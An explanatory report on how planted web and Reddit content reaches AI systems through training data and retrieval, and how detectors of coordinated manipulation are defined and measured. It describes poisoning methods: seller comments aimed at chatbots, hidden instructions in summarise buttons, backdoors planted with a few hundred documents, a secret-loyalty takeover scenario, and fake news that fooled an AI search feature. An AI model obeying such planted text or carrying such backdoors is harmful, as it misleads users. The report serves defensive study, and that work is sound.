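# Detecting coordinated inauthentic manipulation in the web and social data that AI systems use

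## How web and social data reach an AI system

Coordinated inauthentic manipulation is the use of several accounts or websites that falsely appear independent to push a message or make it look more popular than it is. For years it was mainly a problem for people reading social media and search results. It is now also a problem for AI systems, because language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search, learn from web pages and social posts, and many products look up pages while they answer. A firm that wants a chatbot to recommend its product, or a government that wants its account of a war repeated, can place text where crawlers and search engines are likely to find it. Such text is planted content if the aim is for an AI system, or the people it serves, to take it for ordinary evidence.

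Detection means finding planted content, or the accounts behind it, before a developer trains a model on it or a system gives it to a model. How well this works depends on the available records, which become scarcer as text moves from a website to a model. Suppose someone posts two sentences praising a vitamin brand under a question on Reddit, a large discussion site where users post, reply and vote. This comment is user-generated content, meaning text that members of the public can add to a site. It can reach an AI system through training, when a developer includes it in the text a model learns from, or through retrieval, when a system fetches it because a user has asked about vitamins.

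### The training route

Collecting training data usually starts with a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves a copy of each page. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

A site's owner can limit what crawlers collect. A file named robots.txt lists the parts of the site that crawlers may visit. Crawlers can ignore this file, but the owner can also block them by technical means. Reddit restricts many crawlers and sells access instead. It signed licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024 and has sued Anthropic and Perplexity, according to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs 'Would Not Exist' Without Reddit Data* (2026). In July 2026 the agreement with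 Google was close to expiring and the companies were negotiating a renewal, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping* (2026). A licence could in principle include account data along with the text, which an open crawl cannot. What follows assumes a forum that allows crawlers.

The crawler saves each page as it was at the time of the visit. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes files that store the raw page with its technical headers, files that store metadata and links, and files that store only the plain text. On many forums, the raw page includes a username, a posting time and a vote score next to each comment, but not the date the account was created, the network address of the person posting, or an edit made and undone between two visits. Some comments never enter the archive because Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, the code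 that many sites use to load content after the page opens, and because it cuts off very large pages (at 1 MiB until March 2025, at 5 MiB since).

From here on, the model developer controls the process, which starts with converting the raw page to plain text. An extraction tool strips out the page code, menus and other material outside the main text. Usernames and times may remain in the text, but not as labelled fields that a program could sort by. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for organising web text, reports that the widely used extractor Resiliparse does not reliably recover even the publication date, so the pipeline uses a second tool to find it. Only one of the five pipelines compared in the paper extracts metadata.

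Filtering then removes most of the crawled documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of a model with openly documented training data, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. The developers first dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, full of symbols or highly repetitive, then those with common spam phrases, and finally everything that a language classifier did not identify as English. That left 38.8 billion documents. The language filter alone can remove most documents. In *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a similar pipeline for other languages, only about 40% of extracted documents had passed the threshold for English.

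These filters score whole documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that current pipelines do not separate a page's main content from what visitors have added. The two sentences about vitamins therefore pass or fail with the rest of their thread, and if the thread is long and otherwise sensible, they will hardly change the score.

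The Olmo developers then removed duplicates in three steps. Deleting exact copies cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. They next removed near-duplicates, documents that share most of their word sequences with another, and kept only the most recently crawled copy from each group, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they deleted long passages that recurred across the collection, which left 9.7 billion. Removing duplicates avoids wasting computing power on repeated text, but it also discards earlier versions of pages and the record of how many copies existed, which would help in detecting copied propaganda.

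The developers ran the remaining text through two more classifiers, one for topic and one for quality, and sampled more heavily from the text that scored better. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a random crawled page has about a 0.13% chance of getting it into a training set. The fact that a page is in Common Crawl therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned from it.

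During training, the developer runs the text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets a little better at predicting the next piece of text. The weights don't include a list of the training documents or a record of which source a sentence came from.

### What the training set keeps and what the platform keeps

FineWeb, a public English dataset that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, keeps little information about each text. The *FineWeb Datasheet* lists nine fields per record: the text, an identifier, the crawl release, the page address, the crawl date, the location of the archived file, the language, the language classifier's confidence, and the length. The sample record, a description of a peanut-flavoured dessert from a recipe site, does not include the writer's identity, the date of writing or the number of people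 who liked it. The crawl date may be years after the text was posted. Hugging Face also masks e-mail and network addresses in the text to protect privacy.

By comparison, Reddit keeps detailed records on the same kind of text. *JSON*, an old documentation page in Reddit's public code repository, lists for each comment the author, the creation time, the time of any edit, the net vote score, the comment it replies to, the number of user reports and the moderator who removed it, if any. For each account, it lists the creation date, the vote points and whether the owner verified an e-mail address. The documentation for PRAW, a software library for reading Reddit data, still includes the author, creation time and edit status. Only moderators can see the reports, and Reddit deliberately makes the separate totals of upvotes and downvotes on posts inexact to hinder spam bots, although the net score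 is correct.

Platforms also record connection data that outsiders never see. Reddit's privacy policy, as reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, covers IP addresses, browser type, operating system and device identifiers. Such logs can link twenty usernames to one machine. Under the same policy, Reddit deletes IP addresses after 100 days, except the one used to create the account. The web data for Olmo 3 ends in December 2024, and the paper appeared a year later. If an investigator then found a suspicious comment in the dataset, a platform with Reddit's rule would have deleted all but the account-creation address many months earlier.

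Most methods for finding coordinated accounts compare who posted what, and when. A platform can run them on its own records, but a model developer who has only plain text must rely on signs in the documents themselves. Some datasets include more than the text. A FineWeb record points to the archived raw page, where a username may be visible, and at least one dataset on Hugging Face lists how many duplicates and near-duplicates each document has. But going back to the raw pages for billions of records is a large undertaking, and it recovers only what those pages displayed.

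### The retrieval route

Through retrieval, a forum comment can affect an AI system's answers as soon as a search engine has indexed it, whereas the training route takes months. The search engine visits the forum thread and adds it to its index. When a user asks an AI system about vitamins, the system writes one or more search queries, and the search engine returns a ranked list of addresses, each with a short extract (snippet) from the page. The system may stop there or fetch the full page. It then selects and shortens the material and gives it to the model with the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both.

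The amount of text that reaches the model is often tiny. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines three open-source research agents, which run many searches and write a report from the results. The snippets were about 25 words long, and for Reddit threads the agents normally had nothing else, because Reddit blocks the simple page requests they send. Full threads, which the researchers obtained from an archive, typically ran from 2,000 to 19,000 characters, but the agents limited how much of this text they used. One cut the combined material to 1,000 words per step and another to 4,000 words, while the third split pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and kept the three that best matched each section of its report. Whether the vitamin comment reaches the model can thus depend on its position in the thread. If it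 does, the model receives a sentence or two, with little or nothing about the person who wrote it.

Retrieval at least preserves the page's address, and the page is usually still online. The operator of the AI system can log every query and every page it fetched, and can check the live thread for the author and the votes. Outside researchers see less. For example, with OpenAI's and Google's commercial agents, Zhang and colleagues could observe only the sources cited in the finished reports.

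| Step | Who controls it | Record at this step | Missing from this step onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting on the forum | Platform | Account, posting and edit times, votes, reports, removals, connection and device logs | Older network addresses, once the platform deletes them |
| Crawl (training) | Site owner admits or blocks; archive operator fetches | Raw page as sent, links, crawl date | Connection and device logs, account history, edits between visits, content loaded by JavaScript |
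| Text extraction (training) | Model developer | Plain text, page address, crawl date | Labelled usernames, posting times and vote scores |
| Filtering and deduplication (training) | Model developer | Usually one copy of each surviving text, language and quality scores | Rejected pages, earlier versions, usually the number of copies |
| Training | Model developer | Model weights | Any link from a sentence to its source |
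| Search index (retrieval) | Site owner admits or blocks; search engine indexes and ranks | Page address, page text, rank, snippet | Connection and device logs |
| Answering (retrieval) | Operator of the AI system | Queries, addresses, the text placed before the model | Whatever the system cut from the page |

### Undoing a fault

If the vitamin comment turns out to be a disguised advertisement, an operator can fix the retrieval route immediately, without changing the model, by adding the page or the whole site to a blocklist. The next answer will no longer draw on it. However, blocking all of Reddit also removes the honest threads. When Zhang and colleagues dropped all user-generated content from the search results, the planted text disappeared, but the quality of the reports fell.

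Trained weights have no such switch. The developer can delete the comment from the dataset, but the model has already learned from it, and the dependable remedy is to train again on clean data. For Olmo 3, this main stage of training used over 90% of all computing power. At the reported speed of 1,960 pieces of text per second on each processor, training the larger model on 5.5 trillion pieces would take about 780,000 processor-hours, or about a month on a thousand processors. Graf and colleagues found that later rounds of training weakened planted preferences in small models, so DFRLab's claim that a full retrain is the only fix is probably too strong. Graf and colleagues write that a repair "may require retraining models from scratch". Either way, a check before training takes far fewer resources than a repair afterwards.

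### How to measure a detector

Any such check will make mistakes, and researchers describe them with a handful of standard measures. A true positive is a manipulated item that the detector flags. A false positive is a genuine item that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are manipulated, and recall is the share of manipulated items that the detector flags:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

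recall = true positives / (true positives + missed manipulated items)

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 comments, 100 are planted. A detector flags 180 comments, 90 of which are planted. Its recall is 90%, because it found 90 of the 100 planted comments, but its precision is only 50%, because half of the comments it flagged came from honest users.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of examined items that are manipulated. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 comments are planted and the detector works as before. It catches 9 of the 10 but still flags about 91 honest comments, so precision drops to roughly 9%. A detector that performs well on a test set in which half the items are fake can be close to useless on the open web, where the share may be far smaller.

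Many detectors give each item a score and let the user choose the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more manipulation but also flags more honest people. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the share of genuine items flagged at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUROC does not change with the base rate, a detector with a high AUROC can still give moderators mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare.

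Calculating recall requires knowing the total number of manipulated items, including those the detector missed. Researchers know this total when they planted the items themselves or use a labelled dataset. On live data, they can count only the items that someone eventually found.

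## What counts as coordinated, inauthentic and manipulative

To calculate precision or recall, someone must first decide which items are manipulated. This is difficult partly because people use one label for three separate properties: coordination, inauthenticity and manipulation. Suppose twenty Reddit accounts recommend the same vitamin brand in nearly the same words within an hour. They are coordinated if they act more alike than independent people would. They are inauthentic if they mislead readers about who is speaking, how many people are speaking, or on whose behalf. If one employee of the brand runs all twenty accounts, they mislead readers in all of these ways. A pseudonym alone does not make an account inauthentic on a site like Reddit, where readers expect usernames and draw no conclusion from them.

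*Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* (Thiele, Milzner and colleagues, 2025) describes coordinated manipulation as the orchestrated activity of several accounts to make content more visible and deceive audiences. A published summary of the paper divides manipulation into influence and deception, and stresses that inauthenticity is separate. Conduct is manipulative, then, if it aims to change what people believe or do, or what an AI system tells them, by deceiving someone. An open advertisement aims to influence people but deceives nobody. A dissident who posts under a false name to avoid arrest deceives the police about her identity, but she may not want to mislead her readers about anything else.

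### Meta's definition and its revisions

The phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" began as a Facebook rule, introduced in July 2018 when the company announced action against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had used the platform to influence the 2016 US presidential election. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 papers, traces the wording from Facebook's first definition, which covered groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing.

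In October 2019, Meta narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior to several accounts, pages, groups or events that act together to mislead users or Meta, and only if the operation relies mainly on fake accounts. According to the change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, early versions covered deception about the identity, purpose or origin of whoever was behind the accounts, the popularity of content, the purpose of a community, and the source of content. They also covered attempts to evade enforcement.

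A later version, undated in the log, limited the term to "particularly sophisticated" deception that met three further conditions. Operators had to use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic, pursue strategic objectives through a variety of techniques, and primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Of these three conditions, the current version keeps only the one about adversarial methods. It also refers to false identities, where earlier versions referred to fake or inauthentic accounts.

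If the twenty vitamin accounts were on Facebook, they would probably have met Meta's 2018 and 2019 definitions, but not the later one, because selling vitamins is not public debate. They could count again under the current definition if Meta judged the deception sophisticated enough. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, conclude that Meta has narrowed its definition so far that most of the activity it once covered can stay on the platform. That fairly describes the shift towards "adversarial" actors, but dropping the public-debate condition widens the definition for commercial campaigns. The current policy also no longer lists misleading people about popularity, though another Meta rule may cover bought likes. Meta's page on security threats describes coordinated inauthentic behaviour as an effort to manipulate public debate, which does not quite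 match the current policy.

Other platforms use different criteria. Mannocci and colleagues give the example of Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against the Hong Kong democracy movement. Google and Twitter classified it as an influence or information operation. Reddit noted that the material was one-sided and of low quality, but did not think it broke its rules. Researchers often test detectors on the accounts that platforms have removed, so a detector's measured recall depends partly on which company's rules were used to label the accounts.

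Meta's definition also leaves out some deception by real people. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and cancel later. This deceived the organisers about how many people would come and left many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the campaign used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users.

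### The academic definition

Most researchers have either borrowed Facebook's 2018 wording or written a definition to suit their detection method. Mannocci and colleagues collect examples, including definitions based on "a surprising lack of independence", the same action within minutes, and a shared intent. They propose a general definition of coordinated online behaviour as synergic actions that a group of users performs in pursuit of an intent. Synergic actions reinforce one another and can have a larger effect together than separately.

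This definition has three components (actors, actions and intent), and intent is awkward. The survey's examples include sports fans who support their team in unison without having agreed on a goal, and according to the survey, observers usually have to infer intent from actions. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by treating coordinated behaviour as suspicious or exceptional similarity in what users do, whether or not the accounts are authentic. The definition at the start of this section likewise leaves intent out of coordination and assigns it to manipulation, so that each term matches what someone would have to show to apply it.

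Mannocci and colleagues then describe coordination along four dimensions. Authenticity is how genuine and transparent the actors are about themselves. Harmfulness is the damage that results, online or offline, and it depends partly on the observer: the target of a boycott and its supporters will judge it differently. The two vary independently. State-backed disinformation is usually inauthentic and harmful, whereas a hate group whose members post under their own names is authentic and harmful. Participants in the Arab Spring who hid their identities from the authorities are the survey's example of coordination that was inauthentic but largely harmless. (They would count as inauthentic under the narrower definition used here only if they misled readers, for example by posing as several people.)

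Orchestration is the degree of planning. At the high end, a single operator directs a network of automated accounts. The investors who organised on Reddit in January 2021 to drive up GameStop shares planned together but had no central authority. A viral trend needs no planning, because people copy hashtags they see others using. The remaining dimension, time-variance, is how much the behaviour changes over time. Some spammers repeat one fixed pattern. State-sponsored campaigns can run for years and change their topics and tactics as platforms respond, so a detector tuned to one period of a campaign may miss the next.

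### What the definitions leave out

Misinformation is false content, whoever posts it. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what coordinated campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable from an authentic source. Fact-checkers might find nothing wrong with the twenty vitamin comments. Still, misinformation and coordination tend to occur together. Rogers and Righetti report that coordinated networks before the 2021 German election were significantly more likely than others to share sites that fact-checkers had flagged, though they add that nobody has explained the link well. Some of the material may simply be produced for profit and promoted to get clicks.

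Spam is unwanted material sent in bulk, usually to make money, whether or not the sender is hidden. Gleicher places spam and fake engagement under the broader category of inauthentic behaviour, and keeps the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for operations that rely on fake accounts. Automation is distinct from deception. A bot is an account run by software, and a clearly labelled bot that posts storm warnings misleads nobody. People paid to post by hand can deceive readers just as well as bots can. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an online overview of recent research, cites findings that "botting" is often participatory culture rather than manipulation.

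Organic virality is harder to distinguish from coordination because the two can look so similar in the data. Di Marco and colleagues describe how users converge on the same memes and hashtags through shared identity or emotional contagion, without explicit coordination. These users' actions may still be far more alike than expected by chance. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, which examines three information operations, says that researchers and platforms continue to struggle to tell orchestrated campaigns from spontaneous crowd behaviour.

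Ordinary search optimization means changing a page so that search engines rank it higher. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping online content so that AI answers mention or cite it. A vitamin maker that does either by adding clear headings and a table of ingredients to its own website wants influence, but readers can see whose site it is. Either practice becomes inauthentic if the maker sets up ten "independent" review sites that all recommend its product.

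### Hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to cases in which they come apart.

| Case | Coordinated | Inauthentic | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists paste a shared text | Yes | No, if each posts as one person | No, unless the text itself deceives |
| Fans vote together | Yes | No, if each votes once | Disputed |
| Newspapers print one agency story | Yes | No, if they credit the agency | No |
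| One editor invents hundreds of encyclopedia articles | Only through her supporting accounts | Yes | Yes |
| An openly partisan aggregator runs many domains | Yes | No, if every site names its owner | Only if it means readers or AI systems to mistake the sites for separate sources |
| A real person posts one paid comment | No | Yes, if the payment is hidden | Yes, if the payment is hidden |

Activists who paste a shared text can trigger almost any detector. Rogers and Righetti describe animal rights groups that send instructions through a mailing list, and supporters then flood a chosen page with prepared messages. Readers take the number of messages as a sign of how many people care, as they would the size of a march. That impression is accurate if each message comes from a different person who agrees with it. The page's owner may still see the flood as harassment, but that is a complaint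 about harm, and the senders have not lied about who they are.

The disagreement about fans is over what a vote score means. A thousand organised fans who vote for a song make the score more accurate if it measures how many users like the song, but they distort it if readers take it as the opinion of people who happened to come across the thread. Reddit's rules count "vote manipulation" and "community interference" as content manipulation, so real fans with one account each might break a rule without faking anything.

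When twenty newspapers print the same agency story, their text is nearly identical by design, and the credit line shows that all twenty articles rest on one agency's reporting. If the newspapers omit the credit, or text extraction removes it, the articles may look to a model developer like twenty separate reports. Shared links can mislead in a similar way. Rogers and Righetti note that before the 2021 German election, the controversial Epoch Times shared links in much the same way as the editorial networks of FOCUS, a weekly news magazine, and TAG24, a tabloid.

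The encyclopedia case is real. Between 2012 and 2022, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 interconnected articles on Chinese Wikipedia about invented events in Russian history, including a silver mine at Kashin that never existed. She claimed a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to feign support, once holding a conversation with herself. A detector that compares accounts might have linked those accounts to her, but one person wrote the articles, so it would have had little to compare there. A Chinese novelist, Yifan, uncovered the hoax in June 2022 by checking her references and asking Russian speakers about them. Zhemao later said that she had begun by filling gaps in her understanding of the sources and had created the other accounts out of loneliness. Her motive was unusual, but she knowingly presented fiction as history under false credentials.

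Suppose a publisher with a declared political position runs forty news sites with the same articles, and each site names the publisher at the foot of the page. A human reader can discover the shared ownership, but a system that counts domain names cannot unless someone has recorded who owns them. The publisher is not responsible for every mistake a system makes about an open arrangement. But if it set up forty domains so that an AI system would mistake them for forty separate sources, it is trying to deceive the system, even though each site names its owner.

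A paid comment can mislead readers even when it is posted under a real name. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) places astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, on a continuum of authentic and inauthentic publics whose statements may be sincere or insincere. A real customer who takes money to praise a vitamin may like the product, but readers still misjudge on whose behalf she is speaking. A search for coordinated accounts would miss her because she posts only once.

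### Why coordination does not establish manipulation

The newspapers and activists are coordinated without being manipulative, and the paid commenter is manipulative without being coordinated. The argument against treating a coordination detector as a manipulation detector runs as follows:

1. A coordination detector measures how alike the recorded actions of several accounts or sites are.
2. Manipulation requires deception and an aim to influence.
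3. Records of actions seldom show either directly, so an investigator must infer them from further evidence.
4. Honest groups can act as much alike as deceptive ones.
5. Therefore a high coordination score does not, by itself, identify manipulation.

Similarity is relatively easy to measure, because anyone with the available posts can compute how similar they are and check the result. Mannocci and colleagues say that actors can conceal their identity and intent, but that their actions are typically visible and impossible to falsify. The records are slightly less reliable than this suggests, since the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026) lists deleting posts among the ways campaigns hide their traces. Many detectors store the results as a similarity network, a graph that links accounts whose recorded actions resemble each other.

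Establishing deception and intent requires other evidence, such as shared login data, common ownership or a record of payment. The survey therefore separates detecting coordinated groups from characterizing them, which involves trying to establish who the members are and what they want. Even an excellent investigation may not be able to establish this. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, clients usually outsource campaigns to companies that employ people to post or sell fake accounts. Researchers found coordinated link-sharing in support of the German party AfD but could not verify who was behind it. Rogers and Righetti could at least report that the same people administered several AfD fan groups, which comparing posts would not have revealed. Financial regulators face a similar problem when a rule requires proof of intent, because they can see trades but not the purpose behind them.

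Rogers and Righetti provide the most direct evidence that honest groups can look like deceptive ones. They searched Facebook for accounts that repeatedly shared the same links almost simultaneously. They found some influence operations, but mostly other things: media groups sharing news, activists sharing memes, networks advertising gambling or scams, and large public groups that advertisers had hijacked. An influence operation and a set of media groups left nearly the same pattern. The researchers could not separate authentic from inauthentic coordination by tactics alone and had to look at who the actors were. Their study covers one platform and mainly one kind of action, so richer data might separate the groups better, but it shows that honest groups can get a high score in practice.

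Di Marco and colleagues accept this limit in their own labels. They reused 11.3 million tweets about the 2019 UK general election. Earlier researchers had marked users in this dataset as coordinated if they were connected by the top 1% of similarity scores. Di Marco and colleagues could not tell from the data whether those accounts were authentic, so they describe them only as coordinated. Every dataset has a top 1%, so this cut-off will label some accounts as coordinated even if nobody in the data has deceived anyone.

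One objection is that some coordination is too improbable to be innocent. Two strangers may once share a link in the same minute, but coincidence is not a serious explanation when fifty accounts do so every night for a month. The software that Rogers and Righetti used is based on the idea that repeated joint sharing suggests organised intent.

People are poor judges of what is improbable. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares the similarity of each pair of accounts with what chance would produce, given how active the accounts are and how popular the items they share are. In data that included a Cuban information operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the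 time for the more active pair. The typical similarity expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 for those with 500. A fixed threshold would therefore flag many people who merely post a lot.

Better estimates of how much accounts would overlap by chance are of limited help. Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on nine sets of accounts that platforms had attributed to state operations, and on comparison accounts that discussed the same topics. The best version averaged an AUROC of about 0.75. It was almost perfect on the Venezuelan and Cuban operations but scored 0.34 on one Iranian operation, which means that it usually rated a comparison account as more suspicious than an account from the operation. The method does not adjust for shared topics or communities, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may sometimes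 reflect common interests.

The deeper difficulty is that ruling out chance only rules out independence. The newspapers in the table are not independent either. What matters is how much more often deceptive groups show the pattern than honest ones do:

odds of manipulation after seeing the pattern = odds before × (share of manipulative groups that show it / share of honest groups that show it)

Suppose that of 1,000 organised groups, 50 are manipulative and 950 are newsrooms, fan clubs and campaigns. If 90% of both kinds pass a very strict test of improbability, 5% of the flagged groups are manipulative, the same share as before the test. If only 30% of the honest groups pass, the test flags 45 manipulative groups and 285 honest ones, so precision is still only about 14%. Stronger evidence against chance improves precision only if it also excludes more of the honest groups.

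The objection is right about one type of case, in which similar accounts also claim to be independent. Their similarity is then strong evidence of deception. Twenty people may honestly paste the same petition, because a petition is meant for copying. If twenty accounts each write, in the same words, that a vitamin cured their own grandmother's arthritis last spring, it is hard to find an honest explanation. Even then, the matching text shows that most or all of the stories are false, but someone would still have to find out who wrote them and who paid.

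## What manipulators want and what traces each goal leaves

The goal behind a set of matching posts is often easier to work out than who planted them, because the goal limits what a manipulator can write. Someone selling vitamins eventually has to name the brand, while someone who wants a model to misbehave on a secret signal doesn't have to name anything. The goal also affects whether the manipulator targets training or retrieval, how much text they need, and whether their plan still works after someone discovers it.

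Most known or feared cases involve one of seven goals: selling a product, harming a rival or another person, moving the price of an asset, spreading a political narrative, installing a backdoor, degrading models in protest, or joking. Some manipulators have two of these goals at once.

### Selling a product

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides to weekly threads. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some are approved medicines, but companies sell others for muscle growth or anti-ageing with little or no testing in people. The moderators said they made the change because sellers were secretly posting to influence chatbots. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported the decision in June.

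PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that retells the moderators' interviews, describes two tactics. In the simpler one, a brand's account or a paid person recommends the product in a comment, which one moderator regarded as ordinary marketing. He worried more about the second, in which an agency posts a vague question on which everyone has an opinion, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Honest users' replies make the thread popular, and the agency then adds mentions of its client. The accounts often have a history of posts on unrelated subjects, built up in advance to make them look like ordinary members.

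The moderators saw the posts, but they inferred that companies were behind them and were aiming at chatbots. PPC Land and TechSpot both retell the interviews, but neither ties a named seller to particular posts or reports a change in any chatbot's answers. The inference is plausible because firms openly advertise posting to influence chatbots. Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* (2026) reports that one of them, RedRover, promises to publish content through thousands of social media accounts. Such advertisements show that there is a market for the service, but not that it works as promised.

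Sellers want customers now, so they mainly target retrieval. They may need very little text to influence the answer to any one question. In a controlled test that 404 Media described, one sentence at the end of a Reddit comment led a model to recommend a particular Mexican restaurant. But customers ask many different questions, and moderators delete posts, so a seller who wants steady recommendations has to keep posting. Each new post gives investigators another chance to connect the accounts.

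Other sellers promote themselves openly. Il Post, drawing on reporting by The Atlantic, says that the shopping platform Shopify has published at least 60 rankings of e-commerce services on its own site, with Shopify first in each. ClickUp, which makes project management software, has published nearly 300 rankings. These lists are biased but not inauthentic, since visitors can see who wrote them. Il Post also describes buttons on some websites that offer to summarise the page with a chatbot but also secretly instruct it to remember the site as a trusted source. Those instructions are deceptive, and they leave a distinctive trace in the form of text addressed to a chatbot and hidden from visitors.

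### Harming a rival or moving a price

Someone who attacks a competitor has to name the victim but can leave himself out. If a page claims that a vitamin brand contains lead, every other vitamin company might benefit, and so might a former employee with a grudge. The claim may also be true, so an investigator has to check it before asking who published it. Twenty invented customer stories, by contrast, are suspicious however good the vitamin is. Attacks on a competitor need the least text when the victim is obscure, because a search finds few other pages about it. Subjects with so few reliable pages are called data voids.

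Some attacks leave no text for a model developer to examine. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities about AI and studied how supporters and opponents of AI acted against each other. Some supporters proposed reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators or voting together. Some opponents reported AI-generated images as spam, or reposted AI-generated videos to trigger copyright detection. If such a campaign succeeds, honest posts will be missing from the dataset, and only the platform has the reports and votes that would explain why.

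Manipulators who want to move an asset's price have the least time. In a pump-and-dump scheme, they buy an asset, promote it and sell before the price falls back, so their posts have to work within hours or days. They can target systems that read social posts or search results as they appear, since a model trained on the posts would come too late. The posts name the asset, but this barely narrows the list of suspects because everyone who owns it gains when its price rises. Trading records, which are not on the web, are more useful because they show who bought before the posts and sold after them.

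### Spreading a political narrative

A political campaign can use both routes. It wants chatbots to repeat its account of current events and may also want future models to absorb it. The Pravda network, a group of news-like sites that spread pro-Russian material, is the best-known suspected attempt. Such campaigns need far more text than a seller does because they cover many subjects, often in many languages, and may run for years.

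Exposure hurts states less than it hurts a supplement company, which may lose customers and accounts. A state can deny responsibility, open new sites and continue. Copies that crawlers have already collected also stay in the archives after a platform removes the originals. Publishing a list of the sites still lets developers block them, but it may not persuade the operator to stop. The campaign does not need to convince anyone if its purpose is to bury other versions of an event under noise.

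The usual trace is the same claim or slant across supposedly separate sources, but accounts that repeat each other may have nothing to do with politics. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examined posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X had classified as Japanese. It found 734,173 accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese and mostly posted wording that several accounts repeated. Their content was overwhelmingly non-political, even though the researchers counted any post that mixed a political claim with a request for money as political. X had suspended 97% of the accounts by the time the researchers checked.

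Someone who searches for repeated text to find propaganda should therefore expect to find mostly spam, and a search confined to election periods would miss most of the activity. Political campaigns are not necessarily rare, since a careful operator would avoid posting the same sentence repeatedly. The researchers also cite an earlier investigation of an operation that hid state messages among spam-like accounts.

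### Installing a backdoor

A backdoor has to come through training, because the attacker wants the behaviour in the model's weights. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, describes a possible extreme version in which someone gives advanced AI systems a secret loyalty and later uses them to seize power. Nobody has documented such a case.

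The amount of text can be small. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Placing those documents may be harder. If the attacker relied on comments on random pages, with the 0.13% chance of reaching a training set that Graf and colleagues estimate, he would need about 190,000 comments for 250 to get through:

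250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000

The figure is only a rough guide, because an attacker who chose pages well or ran their own sites would need fewer, and because a comment is only part of a document. Still, the figure suggests that a crude attempt would leave a lot of evidence on the platforms involved.

The text itself may reveal much less. A seller's post must contain the brand, but a backdoor document needs only the trigger and an example of the behaviour. A developer might notice an odd string of characters recurring in unrelated documents, but has little to search for if the trigger is an ordinary phrase. The document also doesn't have to show who would gain. The attacker has a strong reason to stay hidden, because he needs the backdoor to remain in place until he uses it. Discovery would ruin his plan, but not necessarily a state campaign.

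### Joking

In late June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI answer feature, Search Assist, showed users a false claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited an article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated report from ABC News. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

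Press reports trace the story to r/poisonAI, a Reddit community that invents news to fool AI systems. The community started in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers, according to *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* in Tom's Guide. Members posted dozens of tributes to Vance, someone forged an obituary from Trump, and commenters played along. One post, reproduced in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, gives Vance's years as 2001 to 2026 and his age as 205. Krytyka Polityczna, a Polish magazine, found that new versions of the president's death still appeared almost daily.

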